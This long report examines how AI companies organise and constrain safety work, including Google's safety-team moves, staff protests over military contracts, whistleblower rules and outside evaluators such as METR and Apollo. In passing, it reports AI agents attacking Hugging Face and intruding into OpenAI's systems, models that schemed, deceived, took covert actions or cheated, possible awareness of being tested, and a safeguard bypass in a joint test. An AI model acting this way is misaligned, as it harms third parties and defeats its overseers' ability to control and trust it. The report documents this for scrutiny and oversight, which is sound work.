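Google has reorganised its safety staff several times without settling on where they belong. In January 2024 its Responsible Innovation team, a small internal watchdog on AI ethics, lost its leader, and the company began to restructure it. The team was part of global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reported that a Google spokesperson promised the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details.

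That April, Google moved other responsible-AI teams from its research division into DeepMind. In *Building for our AI future*, Pichai told employees he wanted the teams "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He also moved some staff to a central trust and safety team, and said the changes would make it clearer who was accountable for what.

In August 2026 Google decided to move DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, into global affairs. Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal obtained the internal email announcing the move. According to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), a summary of her report, the team tests whether Google's models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studies the psychological effects of chatbots. Staff told managers that the move would make them less independent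 and leave them knowing less about what the Gemini developers were building. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but managers refused.

The responsibility team's transfer came in early September, as part of a wider reorganisation, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Demis Hassabis had stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive weeks before. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was leaving with several colleagues to start a company, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

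*Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, an unsigned Daily News summary, adds that the team will keep its access to DeepMind's computers, and that the teams for model behaviour, privacy and security will stay in DeepMind. If this is right, Google has separated the people who test for some of the worst dangers from the people who train the models, without dispersing its safety staff or cutting off their access to computers.

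Placing testers in Google's global affairs department could protect them, since testers who work for the head of a laboratory may hesitate to delay its main product. Global affairs also deals with governments, so it should know what Google has promised them. But its staff have to defend the company to legislators and the press, so they have their own reasons to dislike bad news. A tester there may face less pressure to approve a model but more pressure to soften a published finding. Pichai's argument from 2024 also still applies, because people further from the developers will tend to hear about problems later.

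### How a team without rights can matter

A safety team is strongest when a release cannot go ahead without its work. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a staff body called the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. *Not For Private Gain* cites OpenAI's decision to pause some work on Astra in August 2026 as evidence that the framework still affects decisions. The pause is the clearest example of a safety assessment stopping work at OpenAI, although the company had just been through the Hugging Face attack and might have paused anyway.

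Managers can weaken such a requirement by rewriting it. OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework, the policy that California can enforce, does not give these decisions to the Safety Advisory Group. Managers can also dispute whether the requirement applies. Sutskever alleged that Altman had lied about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review, but the allegation is unproven.

Google has made a similar commitment but has not had to act on it. Helen King, DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said in July 2026 that if a model reached a critical capability level without appropriate safeguards, "we would not be launching". She told Axios that no model had reached that level (*Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026). Six weeks later, news emerged that the responsibility team was leaving DeepMind.

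A safety team can also win support by making the product better. A prominent example is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to produce more of the kind they prefer. Safety researchers, including Leike and Paul Christiano, helped develop it to get AI systems to do what people want. It also made language models far more useful, and in January 2022 OpenAI made models trained this way the default for its paying developers.

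Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher at DeepMind, may have had a smaller success of the same kind. He argued that an AI system trained to win users' approval will learn to flatter them. According to 虎嗅网's *当资本与政治争夺AI，谁有权决定它相信什么？* (2026), a Chinese profile of him, this work has influenced how Google trains Gemini, though the profile does not identify what changed. Flattery annoys many users, so Google had a commercial reason to listen. Superalignment offered current customers much less, because it was working on systems that did not yet exist.

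Some teams rely on a leader whom the chief executive has to take seriously. Sutskever's role at OpenAI fits this description, and the company's promise of compute is the closest thing to a documented result of his influence. But the company did not deliver what the team expected, and he lost his standing after a failed attempt to remove the chief executive. At DeepMind, King has co-chaired an internal review council with the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. The council evaluates research, projects and collaborations. A post like this can pass to a successor, so it is more durable than a friendship with the chief executive, though the company can still abolish it. No public record connects King's position to a particular launch that Google changed.

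Safety teams' remaining influence comes from the embarrassment that a resignation would cause. OpenAI had weakened this influence by making departing employees sign agreements that forbade them to criticise the company or even to admit that the agreement existed. OpenAI could take back all their vested equity if they broke the agreement. After Vox reported the terms in May 2024, Altman said he had not known about the clause, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company would change its paperwork.

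On 28 May, eleven days after Leike's posts, OpenAI's board also set up the Safety and Security Committee. That September, the committee gained the authority to delay releases, which it kept in the 2025 restructuring. The timing suggests that the resignations helped prompt its creation, but OpenAI was also starting to train a new flagship model and might have created the committee regardless. If the resignations did help, the departing researchers may have achieved more by leaving than they had in months of asking for chips. But the committee came too late to save their own team, and each employee can use resignation as leverage only once. People who want to stay can make a similar threat by acting together, as staff at Google and other companies have tried to do with petitions.

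### Does closing a team end its work?

Critics of OpenAI tend to assume that when a company dissolves a safety team, the work stops. The team's former members join groups with launch dates, and the managers who set their targets will usually care more about the next product than about a danger several years away. A defender of the company can answer that a separate team is easy to ignore, while researchers who work alongside product engineers see problems earlier and can fix them without submitting a report. Meyer and Rowan's account of decoupling partly supports this argument, since a company can keep a safety department for show.

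The critics are probably right about Superalignment's most ambitious research. The team was short of compute before it closed, the people who had argued for it left, and Altman and Brockman said openly that they preferred a different approach. The defenders may be right about the safety of current models, which other OpenAI teams were already working on. OpenAI has also continued to do alignment research and has given $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent work created by Britain's AI Security Institute. But when it announced the grant, the company said that some alignment research needs the most advanced models and a lot of compute, which outsiders often lack. If so, grants to outsiders can't replace the work the Superalignment team was meant to do.

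Better evidence would start with whether the 25 people stayed at OpenAI and how they spent their time. If 20 had stayed and spent a quarter of their time on alignment, OpenAI would have had the equivalent of five full-time researchers instead of 25. If those 20 had spent nearly all their time on it and had also changed how product groups trained their models, closing the team would have been an improvement. Counting staff with "safety" in their job titles could not distinguish these outcomes.

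Compute would be harder to manipulate as a measure if the company fixed the definition beforehand. Each quarter, OpenAI could publish the share of its chips' working hours spent on alignment research and how often it refused requests for compute from safety researchers and from everyone else. A falling share would support the critics, especially if the company refused safety researchers more often than their colleagues.

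A delayed release is evidence of a safety team's influence only when the reason for the delay is known. Gemini 3.5 Pro's missed dates, for example, are not evidence of a powerful safety team, because Nolan described a laboratory with stalled models and exhausted staff. A useful record would show who raised a problem, what they found, how long the launch was delayed and what the developers changed. If product groups with safety researchers in them found more serious faults and fixed them before launch, that would support spreading the researchers across product groups. If the groups fixed small faults quickly but nobody ever postponed a profitable release, that would suggest the researchers had become ordinary quality testers.

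Google's transfer allows an unusually clean comparison, because the same 90 people are doing much the same job in a different department. The company could compare two measures from before and after September 2026: how many days before each launch the team first got the finished model, and how many of its objections led to changes in the model. If the team starts to get models later, or its reports lead to fewer changes, the staff who protested were right.

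## Employees acting together at Google and other AI companies

A company can usually replace one researcher who resigns, but replacing hundreds is much harder. Employees who object to their company's plans have therefore tried acting together, mostly through petitions. Google's staff had the best-known success in 2018, when they got the company to give up a Pentagon contract. They have since protested against larger contracts with much less effect. In July 2026, staff from several AI companies instead asked the US government to prepare ways of slowing the whole industry.

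### Project Maven

The US Department of Defense launched Project Maven in April 2017 to analyse video from its 1,100 drones. The project's software would label buildings, vehicles and other objects to help Air Force analysts find targets. Google won an 18-month contract that September and worked through another contractor, ECS Federal. Under the terms, neither side could announce the deal without the other's consent.

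Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed Google's role in the Pentagon AI project in March 2018. Employees then wrote to Sundar Pichai that "Google should not be in the business of war". The Washington Times (2018) reported that they wanted him to cancel the project and to publish and enforce a policy against ever building warfare technology. More than 3,100 people had signed the letter by 4 April, including dozens of senior engineers, according to eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018). The total later passed 4,600, and Firstpost reported at least 13 resignations. More than 700 academics signed a separate letter.

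Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the Maven contract was worth "only" $9 million. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) showed that her sales team had expected $15 million over 18 months and eventually $250 million a year. The team also saw the contract as a way into much larger military cloud contracts.

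The emails came out on 31 May, and the next morning Greene announced that Google would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. Engadget's *Google reportedly won't renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018) cites people at the meeting who said she told them the backlash had been bad for the company. This account is second-hand, but it is unusually direct evidence of influence because the manager responsible for the contract gave the protest as her reason.

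Days later Pichai published Google's *AI Principles*, which listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons whose principal purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. According to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*, Pichai did not say how anyone could hold Google to the list, and he said the company would continue to work with the military on projects such as search and rescue. The principles still seem to have had some effect. That October Google dropped its bid for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. It also said it lacked some of the required security certifications, so it might have lost anyway.

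### Why the protest worked

Giving up Maven cost Google little. The contract brought in about $10 million a year, less than 0.01 per cent of Alphabet's 2018 revenue of roughly $137 billion. Even the hoped-for $250 million would have been about 0.2 per cent. Google could also let the contract run out instead of breaking an agreement with the Pentagon.

Google's AI staff were hard to replace because few people could build advanced AI systems in 2018, and competitors wanted to hire them. Some employees could also block military work without resigning. Early that year, a group of senior cloud engineers refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that Google needed for sensitive government contracts, and managers postponed it. The engineers were withholding specific work that Google could not easily get elsewhere.

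Google also feared publicity. In the leaked emails, Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist of its cloud business, warned that the contract would be "red meat to the media". Employees used the new facts in each leak to organise, and each resignation gave reporters another story. DeepMind's founders negotiated with Google in secret during the same years, so they did not have publicity to help them.

The protest changed what Google did, but it did not stop Maven. The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, said another company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers. Google's internal ethics review had approved this. According to another Intercept report (2019), some employees complained a few months later that Google was still supporting military AI indirectly by giving money and technology to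 other companies.

### The advisory council and the dismissals

Google's staff won again in 2019. On 26 March the company announced an external council of eight people to advise it on AI ethics. One was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Employees objected to her statements about transgender people and immigrants, and more than 2,000 signed a petition to remove her. On 4 April Google dissolved the whole council.

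The petition clearly influenced Google, but it is doubtful whether it made the company safer. The council could only advise and planned to meet four times a year, so Google lost little outside scrutiny when the council closed. But the employees had asked Google to remove one member, and it responded by closing the whole council. After that, managers who disliked outside oversight could argue that any choice of members would cause a revolt.

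Google then became less tolerant of protest. In November 2019 it dismissed four employees who had been active in workplace campaigns, saying they had broken its data-security rules. The four said the company was punishing them for organising. In April 2024 it dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google said they had disrupted work, while the organisers said some of those dismissed had only been nearby. A company may reasonably stop people from occupying an office, but the dismissals gave other employees reason to hesitate before joining the next protest.

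In February 2025 Google removed the list of forbidden applications from its AI principles. In the new text, Google promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", according to SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together to support national security. The employees had asked in 2018 for a policy that Google would enforce. The policy Google adopted lasted almost seven years, but the company was able to withdraw it with a blog post.

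### The Pentagon agreement of 2026

Alexander Turner, the DeepMind researcher who later resigned, expected petitions to fail and planned his early 2026 campaign accordingly. He writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers left, but that it depended on a few people it could hardly replace. The most important was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition asking Dean to stop any military deal that allowed such weapons or mass surveillance.

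Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which the Pentagon was punishing for refusing such a deal. The New York Times then reported that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven in 2018, and that the brief had added to their doubts. Eight years later, the Maven protest was still making Google look like an unreliable military supplier. The Pentagon nevertheless reached an agreement with Google, and Turner saw no sign that Dean had threatened to resign.

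On 27 April, more than 560 employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work. About two-fifths worked in the AI division and a similar share in the cloud division, according to The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026). By the next day, the press had reported that Google had already made its classified agreement with the Pentagon. The letter reached about 1,000 signatures in early May. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military.

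| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified agreement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | More than 4,600 | About 1,000 |
| Known value | $15 million over 18 months | Not public, but a 2025 agreement was worth up to $200 million |
| Google's policy on weapons | No published ban until after the protest | Ban removed 14 months earlier |
| Risk of refusing | Lost sales | Lost sales and possible government retaliation |
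| Organising inside Google | Large mailing lists and an internal social network | Google had closed the network and many of the lists |

Support fell more sharply as a share of the workforce than in number of signatures. Newser's *3K Google Workers Sign Letter to CEO Over Pentagon Work* (2018) put the first 3,100 signatures at not quite 5 per cent of the workforce, so 4,600 would have been about 7 per cent. Alphabet had more than 180,000 employees by 2026, so 1,000 signatures represented about half of 1 per cent. Some employees may never have heard of the letter. A DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) that many colleagues did not know about the agreement because Google had never announced it to them.

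Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told the same reporter that layoffs had weakened employees and that Google had learned from 2018 to restrict internal communication. Google could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms. It could have made part of that argument in 2018, when Amazon and others had competed for Maven. The government's behaviour had changed more. The Pentagon's punishment of Anthropic suggested that Google could lose much more than one contract if it gave in to its staff.

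Ordinary engineers had become easier to replace, partly because AI could do some of their work, while companies were competing harder than ever for leading researchers. This supports Turner's decision to concentrate on Dean. When Dean left in August to start a company, Pichai tried to keep him, so Dean probably did have leverage. Turner welcomed the departure but noted that nothing public connects it to the Pentagon.

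Objections continued after the signing. In May, DeepMind's British staff voted to seek a union, which would be the first at a leading AI laboratory, according to Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026). A union could help protect staff who object from dismissal. But if British law forced Google to recognise the union, Google would only have to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, and could still choose its customers.

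A Google director resigned in June over the military contracts, Collins (2026) reported in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had joined to work on electricity grids, also resigned over them in October. She had stopped working the day after Google announced the agreement, using sick leave and holiday, according to Biddle (2026) in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) cited a BBC report that others had left or were preparing to leave. Google has not announced any change to the agreement.

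### The right to warn

Maven became a public dispute because employees and journalists could discuss it. Many employees of AI companies have signed confidentiality agreements that would make such discussion risky. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and much of what worries AI safety researchers is legal.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

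1. A company would not forbid criticism of it over risks, or punish critics by taking away money they had earned.
2. Staff could report concerns anonymously to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. Current and former staff could discuss risks publicly if they protected trade secrets.
4. A company would not retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other routes had failed.

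OpenAI had already begun to release former staff from their non-disparagement agreements in May, after Vox exposed the agreements, so the letter did not cause this. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign his agreement when he left, expecting to lose shares worth about $1.7 million. His refusal probably did more than the later letter to end the practice. In October 2024, OpenAI published its policy for staff who want to raise concerns. In its revised safety policy that month, Anthropic promised an anonymous way to report breaches and ruled out non-disparagement terms that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

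California went further with a law that took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to managers who can act on it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The letter may have helped, but an earlier California bill had included whistleblower protections before the letter came out.

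The law covers only staff whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An OpenAI safety tester who understood the agents' messages in May 2026 could probably have used it, but a sales engineer who saw the same messages might not have been covered. The law also does not give staff a general right to go to the press, which is the fourth principle.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

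On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then outpace people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

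More than 1,000 people had signed the statement when it came out, and Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, Meta AI's chief scientist and DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

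Executives could sign the letter because it did not ask their companies to give anything up. Mowshowitz praised its wording for this reason in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The letter asked for the means to slow down later, avoided the words "pause" and "slowdown", and did not describe the worst dangers in full. Some headlines still reported that employees wanted an immediate slowdown.

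The request also suited the companies' interests. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which all of them might be better off going slower but each does better by racing, whatever the others do. A rule that binds every company removes the disadvantage of being cautious. This letter asked the government to stop competitors from gaining an advantage, whereas the Maven petition had asked Google to give up money that a competitor would gain.

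Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the idea, Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Amodei published an essay in September calling on AI companies to slow down, and that the heads of other companies joined him. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models later that month and admitted outside assessors in November.

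These were decisions and statements by individual companies, and none of them created the international tools the letter asked for. It is also hard to tell how much the letter influenced them. On the day it appeared, Altman said on a podcast that the industry might have to pace development, but he was responding to the Hugging Face attack, which would have put pressure on him even without the letter. The letter's clearest effect was to show that senior people at competing companies shared the same worry. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, gave this as his reason for signing and hoped companies would start designing the tools without waiting for the government.

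The signatories agreed on little beyond the request. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. If the government proposed a specific limit on training, many of the 1,324 signatories might oppose it.

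Employees also worry about different dangers. Liguori resigned over what militaries were already doing with AI, while many of the researchers who left other companies in 2026 feared losing control of future systems. A company can satisfy one group without addressing the other's concerns. Anthropic, for example, refused the Pentagon's terms but continued to build more capable models.

### Shares, secrecy and replacement

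Technology companies usually pay senior staff partly in shares that they earn over several years. In July, Guggenheim (2026) wrote in *AI & Tech Brief* that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees would soon be worth tens of millions of dollars, and some billions. Suppose an engineer has earned half of a grant worth $8 million. If she resigns, she loses the unearned $4 million, and she may be unable to sell the half she has earned while the company is private. Once the company is listed and any temporary ban on sales has ended, she can sell that half and live on the money. A listing can therefore make it easier to resign for people who have earned most of their shares.

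Classified work also limits protest because employees may never learn of a use they would have opposed. Maven's opponents knew what the software was for, but under the 2026 agreement, Google itself may not know how the Pentagon uses its models. The April letter raised this problem and argued that Google could rule out harmful uses only by refusing all classified work.

A company's workforce also changes when objectors leave. Hirschman's railway lost its most demanding customers first, and a company can lose its strongest critics in the same way. The 13 people who resigned over Maven helped win that dispute, but they had left Google before the next one. People who joined Google after February 2025 chose a company that had dropped its promise not to build weapons, so they are probably less likely than earlier hires to protest against military work.

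### Whom does a petition represent?

Critics of these campaigns argue that petitions can express the views of a small, vocal minority. About 93 per cent of Google's workforce did not sign the Maven letter. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*, a Google spokesman said that most signatories had signed before the company could explain the project. Some employees are proud to work with the military, but few of them are likely to petition for a contract the company already has.

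A missing signature is hard to interpret, though, because an employee who doesn't sign may disagree, have no opinion, fear for her job or never have seen the letter. About a third of the April 2026 letter's signers were anonymous, which suggests that fear kept others from signing. A secret ballot of all staff, with a statement from each side, would measure opinion much better than a petition, but Google has little reason to hold a vote it might lose.

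Even a majority of employees could be wrong. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return in November 2023, and they had large financial interests in the result. Google's engineers are also unelected, unlike the government that sets defence policy, which is a good argument against letting them decide what the military may buy. The Maven protesters never had that power, since the Pentagon found another supplier. They were deciding what they would help to build and trying to persuade Google to make the same choice.

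A group doesn't need to be representative of the workforce to have leverage. The engineers who refused to build the air gap were a tiny part of Google's workforce, but they delayed it because the company needed them to do the work. A thousand signatures in 2026 achieved less, because Google could sign the agreement and still keep most of the people who objected to it.

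## Outside evaluators that depend on the companies they test

An outside evaluator is an organisation that tests AI models or safeguards without being part of the company that makes them. Unlike employees, who are already inside the company they want to change, it needs the company's permission to start work.

An outside evaluator gets to use a company's model before the public does, and sometimes also sees the model's written reasoning, its training data or the systems that monitor it. In return, the company gets tests that its own staff may lack the time or skill to design. It also gains credibility, because it can tell customers and governments that outsiders have looked for problems.

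The company usually has more leverage than the evaluator. Only OpenAI can give evaluators access to an unreleased OpenAI model, and it can choose among several evaluators or release the model without them. But OpenAI cannot provide an independent assessment of itself, and it needed one much more after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

### One review from start to finish

That summer two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies whether developers could lose control of such agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms, which left OpenAI able to limit the work at every stage:

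1. **Information.** Each nonprofit sent one researcher, who could read internal code and documents and talk to some of the technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on its devices, which never left the building.
2. **Time.** The review lasted three weeks, from 21 July to 11 August. It covered the monitoring system as it stood on and before the first day, although OpenAI was already expanding it.
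3. **Repairs.** The researchers found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.
4. **Publication.** OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose where it had done so.
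5. **Future access.** OpenAI has since reached a preliminary agreement with METR on another review of its monitoring, but nothing obliged it to invite METR back.

A company seldom has to refuse an evaluator further access openly, because it can let their agreement lapse without giving a reason. An evaluator that wants to return has to consider this while writing its report.

### Three evaluators compared

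Apollo Research, based in London, looks for *scheming*, in which an AI system secretly works against its developers. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government. Like METR, both test unreleased models from the leading companies.

| | METR | Apollo Research | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Donations and a small European Union contract | Has included contract work for the UK institute | British government |
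| Support from developers | No money, but free use of their models | Has consulted for them | OpenAI gave $7.5 million to a research fund it created |
| Right to publish | Negotiated with each company | Negotiated with each company | Publishes some results |
| Legal standing | Private nonprofit | Private organisation | Public body, but not a regulator |

METR also refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies, although many of them are rich and worried about AI. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has said that this independence makes it harder to compete with those companies for staff. Taking the companies' money would help METR hire, but would make its opinion of them less credible.

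The three organisations are financially linked. The UK institute helps fund METR and hired Apollo Research to develop tests for deception. If the British government cut the institute's budget, METR and Apollo, two of its possible substitutes, might lose money too.

The institute is a government body and doesn't need to raise donations. But when the government set it up in 2023, it said the institute would not be a regulator, and no British law requires developers to hand over their models. Its American counterpart also began with voluntary agreements. In November 2024 the two published their first joint test, of an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released a month earlier. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reported that testers had got the model to give answers its safeguards should have blocked.

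METR's early work was even less formal. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described its first tests for Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots and acknowledged that it had no formal arrangements or access commitments. By May 2026, according to METR's *Why donate?*, it could publish a risk assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part. Working with four companies at once gives an evaluator some protection, because if one withdraws, the project can continue and readers will notice which company is missing.

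### What the tests changed

In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Apollo had advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, even inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic released a later version. It said its own staff had found much the same problems and had since reduced them, so Apollo's warning may have confirmed a decision Anthropic would have made anyway. Apollo's results covered only the early version, so readers had to rely largely on Anthropic for the claim that the released version was better.

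Apollo's work with OpenAI that year affected how the company trains models. Apollo and OpenAI trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reported that o3's rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent, and o4-mini's from 8.7 per cent to 0.3 per cent. Some serious failures remained. It is also hard to rule out that the models behaved better partly because they recognised that they were being tested.

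The 2026 monitoring review had the most direct effect. OpenAI says it fixed faults that the outside reviewers found and that their findings "helped strengthen safeguards". Both sides had an interest in calling the review a success, but a company has little reason to invent security flaws in its own systems.

Other tests suffered from too little time or the wrong kind of access. In April 2025, METR said it had evaluated o3 "in a relatively short time" and expected that more effort would have revealed greater abilities. Lack of time was not the main problem in July 2026, when agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists its tests of that model, including pre-release versions, under 9 July, only days before the agents took part.

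Most of the attacking agents ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a testing programme tied to product launches would not have reached it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that examining a finished model shortly before launch could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. The risk also depended on OpenAI's monitoring and procedures, which an evaluator cannot judge by testing the model alone.

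### Six days on site after the attack

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to investigate what its agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. On 29 July the parties agreed on seven questions about matters such as which models took part, what instructions they had and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI chose the period to investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and added the seventh question, which asked whether the design of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour.

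Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their raw reasoning. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

Several things were closed to them:

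- They could not put questions to the prototype behind most of the attack. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either.
- They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and had to request data.
- They did not examine related behaviour in training since May, or the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.
- They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned repairs.

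The investigation therefore explained the agents' conduct much better than the company's. It could not determine whether managers should have stopped the tests in June or whether the new precautions were adequate. The seventh question was reasonable, since many of the tasks were impossible and this pushed agents towards cheating. But it focused on the test, while OpenAI's safeguards were outside the investigation's scope.

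OpenAI deserves credit for giving the investigators more access than it had promised. It first agreed to two days on site, and it supplied only about 285 transcripts for the first two visits. It provided the rest for the third visit, after the investigators pointed out gaps. Under the original plan, they would have had to write their report from about a fifth of the transcripts they eventually read. The extra access made the report better, but the investigators had no right to any of it.

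The evaluators depended on OpenAI for analysis as well as data. Many transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, do much of the reading. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. A competitor's model might have been a useful check, but using one would have required OpenAI to let its confidential records reach that competitor.

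OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the investigators' report and allowed it no more than thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. In return, the investigators could state publicly whether anything important had been removed without explanation, and they said that nothing had. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, their work informed the company's own analysis, though they did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

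METR wants independent researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, with the power to run the models involved and analyse training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In August, METR could not run the main model, and its remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

### The promise of employee-like access

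On 12 September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei said such evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the contract talks told Reuters, according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* in The Indian Express. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. Both companies feared losing trade secrets, which is reasonable because evaluators may work at a competitor the next month. One proposed remedy was to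 bar an evaluator's embedded staff from working at two companies at once. METR lists 25 technical staff, so under that rule, assigning six to each of four companies would leave one person for all its other work.

The two most detailed agreements to emerge differ in how much they let the company decide. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports METR's terms, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports some of Apollo's.

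| | METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Apollo at OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information it considers infeasible, unsafe or commercially harmful to share |
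| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings, but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Reply to redactions | METR can challenge them publicly | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

METR is in a stronger position than Apollo because its agreement limits what Anthropic can refuse. Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI decide what is too sensitive, and much of what matters about a model's training is commercially sensitive. Still, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its limits publicly as essential, and OpenAI granted that right.

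Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting firm. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic will directly pay Accenture, the first embedded evaluator it named. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company with which they have other significant business. Accenture could easily survive losing one fee, which a small nonprofit might not, but it also has a commercial interest in Anthropic's success.

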